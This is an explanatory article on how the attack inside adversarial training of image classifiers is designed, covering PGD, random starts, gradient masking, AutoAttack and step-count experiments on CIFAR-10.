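# How the attack used inside adversarial training is designed, and how its design affects robustness

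## How adversarial training attacks its own model, and how the result is tested

Adversarial training trains a neural network, usually an image classifier, to resist small malicious changes to its input. At every training step, an algorithm called the inner attack slightly alters each training image to raise the current network's error. The network then trains on the altered images with their original labels. After training, researchers run other, usually stronger attacks to measure how much resistance the network has gained.

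Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training responds to this weakness. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as a point $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ and $f(x+\delta)\ne y$. Whether a network is robust therefore depends on the chosen norm $\|\cdot\|$ and radius $\varepsilon$. Most work on the attacks used inside adversarial training uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm, every pixel value may shift by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction at the same time, so the permitted inputs form a box around the image.

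### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class). The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on these changed images. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no permitted change would produce an error, whatever algorithm an attacker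 used.

That guarantee needs the true maximum, and nobody can compute it for a network of useful size. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, point out that the problem is NP-hard, so training has to make do with an approximation. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats this update:

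$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta_k),\,y)\big)\Big),\qquad k=0,\dots,K-1$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the result to the box, which in the $\ell_\infty$ case means clipping each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. $K$ is the number of steps, so PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps. The run begins at $\delta_0$, which is either zero (the clean image) or a random point in the box (a random start). A restart repeats the run from a new random point and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

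TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, trains on clean inputs and adds a penalty for how much an attack changes the model's prediction.

### Two pixels, worked through

As an example, consider a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) whose input is an image of two pixels. Its score is $2x_1-x_2$, and it assigns the first class when the score is positive. The input (0.50, 0.80) belongs to the first class and has a score of 0.20, so the classifier classifies it correctly. The attack starts from this clean input, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.04$.

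The loss rises when the score falls, so its gradient is a negative multiple of the weights. The sign of that gradient is (−1, +1), so the attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second.

| Step | After the move | After clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.84) | (0.46, 0.84) | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.88) | (0.42, 0.88) | −0.04 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.92) | (0.40, 0.90) | −0.10 |
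| 4 | (0.36, 0.94) | (0.40, 0.90) | −0.10 |

The label flips at the second step. The third step goes outside the permitted square, the projection moves the point to the corner, and further steps change nothing. The score has fallen by 0.30, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or $0.1\times(2+1)$. No point in the square has a lower score, because each pixel has already moved as far as allowed in its harmful direction. Zhao shows that the distance to the nearest error is the starting score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.20/3 or about 0.067. Because 0.05 is less than this distance, no attack with $\varepsilon=0.05$ could have changed this input's label.

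Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to explain why imperceptible changes have such large effects. With $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values even though each one changes only slightly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value and each pixel value changes by 0.03, the score shifts by about 0.9. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

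PGD is unnecessary on a linear model, because one step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean input reaches the corner. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, and it is exact in the linear case. A random start doesn't change the result either, because the gradient has the same sign everywhere. Every run ends in the same corner if it has enough steps to get there (at most five in the example).

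In a neural network, however, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a pixel that should be decreased at the clean image may need to be increased a little further along. If the gradient replaces the weights, the formula with the absolute values still holds approximately, but only near the point where the attack computed the gradient. The attack therefore takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. The worst point may no longer be a corner. Different starting points can lead to different local maxima, and the algorithm cannot determine whether a better one exists.

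To see how bad this is in practice, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods would hardly ever find them.

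A single-step attack such as FGSM is not as reliable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples and cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at large radii, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that one step produces and had no resistance to PGD.

### What the attack costs, and what its designer must choose

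Each PGD step takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. An ordinary training update needs one pass of each kind, so adversarial training with $K$ PGD steps adds $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes to every update. *Fast is better than free* (2020) estimates that this slows training by roughly a factor of $K$.

A more detailed count gives a slightly lower figure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes when it produces gradients for the weights, but only about one when it produces gradients for the pixels alone. An ordinary update is then equivalent to three forward passes and ten PGD steps to twenty, so plain adversarial training takes 23. For TRADES, which also runs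 the clean images through the network, they count 27, nine times the compute of an ordinary update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that a seven-step run on small images took about four days on one graphics card. Gowal and colleagues needed an hour and a half for a ten-step run, but used 32 cores of Google's specialised chips.

Expense is one motive for tinkering with the inner attack, and the hope of a more robust network is the other. Whoever sets one up has to settle:

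- the number of steps $K$ and their size $\alpha$;
- the starting point, clean or random;
- the radius $\varepsilon$, which can differ from image to image and need not equal the radius used in testing;
- the loss that the attack climbs, which need not be the loss that the network trains on;
- when to stop, for instance after a fixed number of steps or as soon as the label flips;
- how much each attacked image counts in the update;
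- whether any of this changes as training goes on.

### Why one failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack, so it depends on which attack is used. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that input, but the remaining inputs may also have adversarial examples that a better search would find. Accuracy under any single attack is therefore only an upper limit on true robustness.

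Stronger attacks give a tighter upper limit on a network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues (2017) measured the same network's accuracy at 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern for individual inputs by tracking them through a 20-step attack. In a moderately robust network, some inputs were misclassified early and others only after many steps. The latter would have looked robust under a shorter attack.

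A lower limit on robustness requires a certificate, a proof that no point in the box changes the label. Such proofs exist for some networks, but Gowal and colleagues noted in 2020 that the robustness they guaranteed was lower than the robustness adversarially trained models showed under attack. Researchers have mostly relied on attacks and on making them stronger.

The problem is worst when the network's gradients are useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. Multiplying both weights of the two-pixel classifier by 1,000 produces this effect. The classifier's decisions don't change, so (0.40, 0.90) is still an adversarial example. But the score at the clean input is now 200, so the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic, and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. PGD started from the clean input therefore never moves, and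 a careless tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust.

Gradients also vanish in real networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published defence whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Dividing its logits (the raw class scores, before the network turns them into probabilities) by a constant changed no decision but made the same PGD attack far more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found vanishing gradients in networks that read marks on ballot papers, although these networks were not intended to include a defence.

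Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced masking in published defences to three causes: operations that have no usable derivative or are numerically unstable, randomness in the network or its input, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. They also listed five signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
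- a black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, does better than a white-box attack with full access;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, which is a large part of why it became the standard.

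The list of signs is better at detecting masking than at ruling it out. Athalye and colleagues warned that it might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes all five checks even though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

Adversarial training can also produce gradient masking, because the outer minimisation rewards any network on which the inner attack fails to raise the loss. The attack may fail because the network is robust, or because the network's gradients don't help the attack find a higher loss. Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven attack steps often produces masking unless the designer takes special care. They also found masking in MART, a variant that treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones. One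 large MART network kept 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under stronger attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), later work found masking under some settings of TRADES as well. A new inner attack that gives high accuracy under PGD-20 may therefore have trained the network to resist PGD-20 and little else.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a test would not depend on testers tuning an attack by hand for each defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

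The first attack is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The second uses the same search with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary rather than for the highest loss inside the box. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

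Croce and Hein ran the set of four attacks on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. The results for four of the CIFAR-10 models they tested show why a tester wants all four attacks. The first two rows are PGD adversarial training and TRADES, and the other two are defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The figures are percentages of correct answers at a radius of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

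| Model | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaling-proof loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

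The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on the first two models. The third model appears very robust under cross-entropy PGD but has no robustness. On the fourth, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and the gradient-free attack succeeds more often than every gradient-based attack, which is one of the five signs of gradient masking.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based a public leaderboard on it. They also invited adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack warns that it may have overestimated robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

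### The usual benchmark

Nearly all the comparisons use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32-by-32 in colour and divided into ten classes. The radius is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Most of the networks are ResNet-18s, which are fairly small with 18 layers, or Wide ResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the basic width, and 36 million weights; WRN-70-16 has 267 million. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, and tests them with PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack.

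In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models for this setting on the leaderboard. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. The robust models' clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. A score of 100% under AutoAttack is not a sensible target, because people also misclassify some of the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to defeat the group's best network, and estimated that about one in ten no longer fits its original label.

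Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times with identical settings, and its accuracy under a strong suite of attacks was 50.80% ± 0.23%. If a new inner attack gains half a point in a single run, the gain could easily be luck. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, without changing the inner attack, raised the accuracy to 58.41%.

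## The 2017 recipe: seven steps, a random start and one fixed radius

Most CIFAR-10 work still uses the attack settings that Mądry and colleagues chose. They gave every image the same radius, 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and ran seven PGD steps of size 2 from a random point in the box. For MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A radius of 0.3 would ruin most photographs, but a digit keeps its shape because nearly all its pixels are black or white.

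In both attacks, the steps add up to less than the width of the box. On CIFAR-10, the seven steps cover 14 units and the box is 16 units wide. On MNIST, the steps add up to 0.4 and the box is 0.6 wide. A pixel value that starts at one edge therefore can't reach the other, so an unlucky random start can put the worst corner out of reach.

### What the trained networks withstood

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training it classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. PGD training changed the picture:

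| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Runs per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD-40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| PGD-100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| PGD-40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| PGD-100 | 20 | 89.3 |
| PGD-40 with the Carlini and Wagner loss | 1 | 94.0 |
| PGD-40 computed on a separately trained copy | 1 | 96.0 |

This protection depends closely on the training radius, and accuracy drops sharply soon after 0.3. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter is a brightness threshold that outputs zero for any pixel below a cutoff, so small changes to a dark pixel disappear.

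CIFAR-10 was much harder. The wide residual network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 and 46.8% under 30 steps with the Carlini and Wagner loss. Attacks made without access to the network were far less effective. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD-7 images computed on a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those computed on a copy trained only on clean images. Mądry and colleagues also invited outsiders to attack their networks, and their 2018 conference version reports that no CIFAR-10 submission had lowered accuracy below the 64% from their own attack.

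To find out how much the inner attack mattered, they trained the same wide network in three ways:

| Training images | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-7 (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained network does better on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. Researchers call this label leaking. The one-step change depends on the true label so regularly that the network can learn to recognise the label from the change itself. Against PGD, the FGSM-trained network does slightly worse than a network with no adversarial training. At small radii the problem mostly goes away, because the loss is close to linear inside the box and FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD.

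When Mądry and colleagues used PGD training on very small networks, the trained networks predicted one class for every image, even though the same networks could learn the task from clean images.

### One hundred thousand starts

PGD finds local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether these are good enough to train on. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image on five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, for both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. In a smaller experiment, they tracked the loss at each step of 20 runs per image. It levelled off after a few steps, at a similar value in each run.

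The losses clustered tightly although the end points were far apart, and they were much lower for the PGD-trained networks. The final perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point in the box.

They inferred that any one of these maxima is representative of the rest, and conjectured that a network robust to PGD would therefore resist every attack that relies only on gradients. They compared this to cryptography, which promises security only against attackers with limited computing power. The conference version makes the stronger claim that PGD reliably produces examples of "(near) maximal loss".

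Training needs good maxima because of Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. If $\delta^*$ is the only maximiser of the loss for the current weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)=\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y).$$

The theorem implies that the trainer can lower the worst-case loss by finding the worst image and training on it like any other image. It assumes that the loss is smooth and that the attack finds its exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds for these networks.

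They also extend the result to cases with several maximisers, but there the argument fails. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and two possible attacks, with losses $\theta$ and $-\theta$. At $\theta=0$ the attacks tie, and the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. A gradient step computed from either attack lowers that attack's loss but raises the other's, so the worst-case loss increases. The restart experiment showed a similar situation, with many separate maxima of almost equal loss. New random starts probably reduce the problem, because successive updates then train the model against different maxima. In practice, the loss on attacked images did fall steadily during training.

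### What similar losses leave open

If 100,000 runs produce no outlier, then with 95% confidence, no more than about 3 in 100,000 starts would reach a better maximum. Random sampling could still miss a very wide region of starts that lead to one, because a CIFAR-10 box has 3,072 dimensions. For example, a region spanning 99% of the box's width in every dimension fills only $0.99^{3072}$ of its volume, or about $4\times10^{-14}$. This is only an illustration, since the sets of starts that lead to a given maximum aren't box-shaped.

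The 100,000 starts are also less varied than they look. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that random points in the box give nearly the same network outputs.

None of this proves that better attacks exist. The most direct evidence comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, who ran very long attacks on a PGD-trained ResNet-18:

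| Attack | Runs per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy | 1 | 52.45 |
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy | 10 | 52.31 |
| PGD-1000, Carlini and Wagner loss | 1 | 50.64 |
| PGD-1000, Carlini and Wagner loss | 10 | 50.55 |
| AutoAttack | – | 48.51 |

Nine extra cross-entropy runs lowered accuracy by 0.14 points, consistent with the restart experiment. Changing the loss lowered it by almost two points, and AutoAttack lowered it by almost four. The cross-entropy runs gave similar results to one another but still missed adversarial examples for nearly 4% of the test images.

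One reason is that a high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee an error. If at one point the true class has probability 0.30 and no other class exceeds 0.25, the cross-entropy is 1.20, but the prediction is correct. If at another point the true class has 0.40 and a wrong class has 0.45, the cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the first point, even though only the second is misclassified.

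On MNIST, even plain restarts strengthened the attack. Twenty PGD-40 runs instead of one raised the error rate from 6.8% to 9.6%. This may be partly because PGD-40 runs are too short to cross the box, but PGD-100 can cross it, and restarts still raised its error rate by 2.5 points. The threshold filters are another likely cause. A pixel just below the cutoff has no gradient through such a filter, even though brightening it slightly would change the output, so whether PGD can use that pixel depends on where the run begins.

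The conjecture therefore holds up fairly well for PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10, where a stronger attack lowers accuracy by only a few points. But it doesn't help with a fault that all the runs share, such as gradient masking.

### One run in training, several in testing

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack once per image in each training update and saw no benefit from restarts. Each image gets a new random start in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so over the 110 epochs that Pang and colleagues use, it gets 110 starts, though the network is slightly different each time. Running the attack ten times per image in every update would also take ten times as much computation.

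A mediocre run of the attack also does little harm in training, because an image with nearly the highest loss has nearly the same effect on the network. In testing, if the attack misses an adversarial example, the image is counted as robust. Pang and colleagues therefore use five restarts to test and none to train, and *Fast is better than free* reports results against a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

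### Other places to start

Standard adversarial training usually starts the attack with uniform noise over the whole box. TRADES instead adds a little Gaussian noise to the clean image. It needs the noise because its inner attack maximises the difference between the predictions for the clean and the altered image. At the clean image this difference is at its minimum, zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD would never move.

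Pang and colleagues found a gap of about five points in robust accuracy between the original TRADES settings and another group's. The two used different noise for the random start, but they also differed in weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and in how they handled batch normalisation. Changing weight decay alone moved PGD-10 accuracy by 4.5 points in Pang and colleagues' tests, so the noise probably contributed little to the gap.

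The simplest place to start the attack is the clean image. Against an already trained network, this seems to work about as well as a random start. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports 43.27% accuracy under a seven-step attack from the clean image and 43.2% from a random start.

One-step training is a different matter. *Fast is better than free* compares three starts with the same step size of 8/255 and tests with PGD-50:

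| Start of the one-step inner attack | Clean (%) | PGD-50, ten restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation left over from the previous batch | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Uniform noise | 85.32 | 44.01 |

The leftover perturbations were computed for different images, yet they work nearly as well as noise as starting points. The benefit evidently came from starting somewhere other than the clean image.

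Chen and colleagues argue that the random start helps by smoothing the loss. A single long step only works if the loss surface is smooth, and taking the gradient at a random nearby point amounts to climbing an average of the loss over the neighbourhood, which is smoother than the loss itself. In their measurements, one-step attacks from the clean image sometimes lowered the loss. They also discuss Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rival explanation, that the random start helps because it makes the final change smaller. At least the premise holds, since with a uniform start, a step of $\varepsilon$ and clipping, the average change per pixel is three quarters of $\varepsilon$.

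The kind of noise matters. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) traces the successive attempts. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel by the same small amount in a random direction, which did not make one-step training reliable. Uniform noise worked at the usual radius but failed at larger ones. A later method, N-FGSM, draws noise from a box larger than the permitted one and omits the final clipping, so its training images can lie outside the radius. Chen and colleagues instead chose a random point among the network's outputs, then searched the box for an image that produces roughly that output. They report that this matched the robustness of the original TRADES in about a third of the training time.

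No one seems to have run an equivalent three-way comparison for multi-step training, changing only the start. The near-tie on finished networks suggests that the effect would be small, but it doesn't measure how a different start would affect a network over 100 epochs of training.

### Keeping the perturbation from the last epoch

A trainer can also begin each attack where the previous epoch's attack on the same image ended. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this in a method called ATTA. The method relies on the network changing little between epochs, so that old adversarial examples still work on the new weights. On CIFAR-10, attacks built up at one step per epoch over ten epochs reached the same loss as a fresh PGD-12 attack.

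Training code randomly shifts and flips each image, which leaves the stored perturbation misaligned. ATTA undoes the shift and flip before storing the perturbation. Without this correction, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. ATTA also discards all perturbations every ten epochs, because those from early training soon become outdated.

| Training of a WRN-34-10 | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Minutes |
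|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.18 | 22.30 | 435 |
| ATTA, one step | 85.71 | 50.96 | 134 |
| PGD-10 | 87.49 | 47.07 | 2,027 |
| ATTA, ten steps | 83.80 | 54.33 | 690 |

The start is probably not the whole reason for the seven-point gain at ten steps. Both ten-step methods compute ten attack gradients per image per epoch, so reuse saves no time. ATTA finished sooner mainly because it trained for only 40 epochs, while the PGD baseline used the settings recommended in its original paper. Shorter training can raise robustness by itself, because adversarially trained networks overfit late in training. Pang and colleagues later trained the same architecture with ordinary PGD and better settings, and reached 86.07% accuracy on clean images and 56.60% under PGD-10 with five restarts. With TRADES, the gain from ten-step ATTA was only 0.74 points.

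The case for reuse is stronger when the attack takes only one step. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) develops reuse for this setting, taking the starting point from the previous batch, the previous epoch, or a running average of an image's gradients over all earlier epochs.

### The default in 2026

Multi-step training has mostly kept the random start and fixed radius. The experiments in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, use PGD-10 with a radius of 8/255 and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$, and follow earlier papers, some from 2025 and 2026. That step size is 2/255, the same as in 2017. The only change to the 2017 numbers is from seven steps to ten, which lets the attack cross the box from one side to the other.

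Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also keep the radius of 8/255, and test with PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, still repeat the old conjecture, describing PGD as widely recognised as "a universal first-order adversary". But they too treat AutoAttack as the standard test.

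## What happens when only the number and size of the steps change

Gowal and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit of extra attack steps. They trained more than 150 robust networks, mostly varying one setting at a time. One experiment varied the number of steps $K$ from 1 to 16, while others changed the radius or the loss that the attack maximizes.

### From one step to sixteen

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a radius of 8/255. They also ran each experiment with the 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. They trained two networks per setting, regularly tested them with PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images, and kept the checkpoint from each run that was most robust on those images. They reported the better of the two networks.

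The final test combined three attacks on all 10,000 test images. Two used AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with the loss that is unaffected by rescaling, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The third was MultiTargeted, which tries to raise each wrong class above the true one in turn, with 200 steps and ten restarts. On a published network, this suite gave a robust accuracy of 53.38% and AutoAttack gave 53.42%, so the results are comparable with AutoAttack scores.

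The step size followed the rule

$$\alpha=\max\left(\frac{1.25\,\varepsilon}{K},\ 0.007\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=8/255$, the product $1.25\,\varepsilon$ is 10/255, so a single step has size 10/255 and four steps have size 2.5/255 each. From six steps on, the minimum step size of 0.007 (about 1.8/255) applies, so the total distance grows with every added step.

| Steps | Step size (/255) | Total distance (/255) | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Under attack, extra images (%) |
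|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14.3 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 58.87 |

Gowal and colleagues report a gain of 2.59 points from increasing four steps to eight, although the accuracies in their table differ by only 2.14. Going from eight steps to ten added 0.75 points, and going from ten to sixteen added 0.51.

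Sixteen steps are probably a little better than ten, though the last gain is small enough to question. The gain of 0.51 points is about twice the spread of the ten-step figure, which is the mean of ten runs (±0.23). The sixteen-step figure comes from the better of two networks, but this should add little more than a tenth of a point. With the extra images the gain was 0.46, again about twice the spread.

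In a footnote, however, Gowal and colleagues write that using more steps "did not provide significant improvements". That is fair in practice, because the extra half a point of robustness takes about 50% more computation by Bartoldson and colleagues' way of counting. In Gowal and colleagues' study, averaging the network's weights during training gained 1.41 points with almost no extra computation.

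The attacks with more steps can also travel further, so the sweep changes both the number of steps and the reach. With a random start and 10 units of travel, 62.5% of pixel values can reach the edge of the box where they do the most harm. The share rises to 89% with 14.3 units and 100% with 17.9. Some of the gain from four to eight steps may therefore come from the longer reach. From two to four steps, the reach stayed the same and accuracy under attack rose by only 0.16 points, though it rose by 1.56 with the extra images.

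### Why one or two steps can fail

A simple example shows how training with too few attack steps can produce gradient masking. Suppose $t$ measures the distance from the clean image ($t=0$) to the edge of the box ($t=1$) along the direction of the gradient's sign, and the network has learned the loss

$$\ell(t)=0.2+8t(1-t).$$

The loss is 0.2 at both ends and peaks at 2.2 in the middle. In terms of probability, the network gives the true class 82% at the ends and 11% at the peak. With Gowal and colleagues' rule for the step size and a start from the clean image, the attacks end in very different places:

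| Steps | Step size | Path of $t$ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 → 1 (clipped) | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0 → 0.625 → 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0 → 0.3125 → 0.625 → 0.3125 → 0.625 | 2.08 |

The single-step attack goes past the peak. The two-step attack also goes past it on the first step, but the gradient there points back, and the second step returns to the clean image. In both cases the network trains on an image it already classifies well, so the training loss does not penalize the peak. The four-step attack ends close to the peak.

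Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this kind of bending in real networks. Their local-linearity measure is the largest error, anywhere in the box, of a straight-line prediction of the loss:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\Big|.$$

In the example, the straight line predicts a loss of 8.2 at the edge and the true loss is 0.2, which is an error of 8. The measure is useful because of a simple bound that follows from the triangle inequality:

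$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

An attack can raise the loss by following the slope at the clean image or by exploiting the curvature around it. A one-step attack from the clean image uses only the slope, so a network can defeat it with a highly curved loss and still be vulnerable to attacks that take the curvature into account.

Qin and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. They estimated $\gamma$ on the training images with a 50-step search, and tested the networks with a MultiTargeted attack of 200 steps and 20 restarts.

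| Steps in training | Order of magnitude of $\gamma$ | Clean (%) | MultiTargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

A cross-entropy of 10 means the true class has a probability of less than one in 20,000, so an error of that size is very large. When the number of steps increases from two to four, the error falls about a hundredfold and the model becomes robust.

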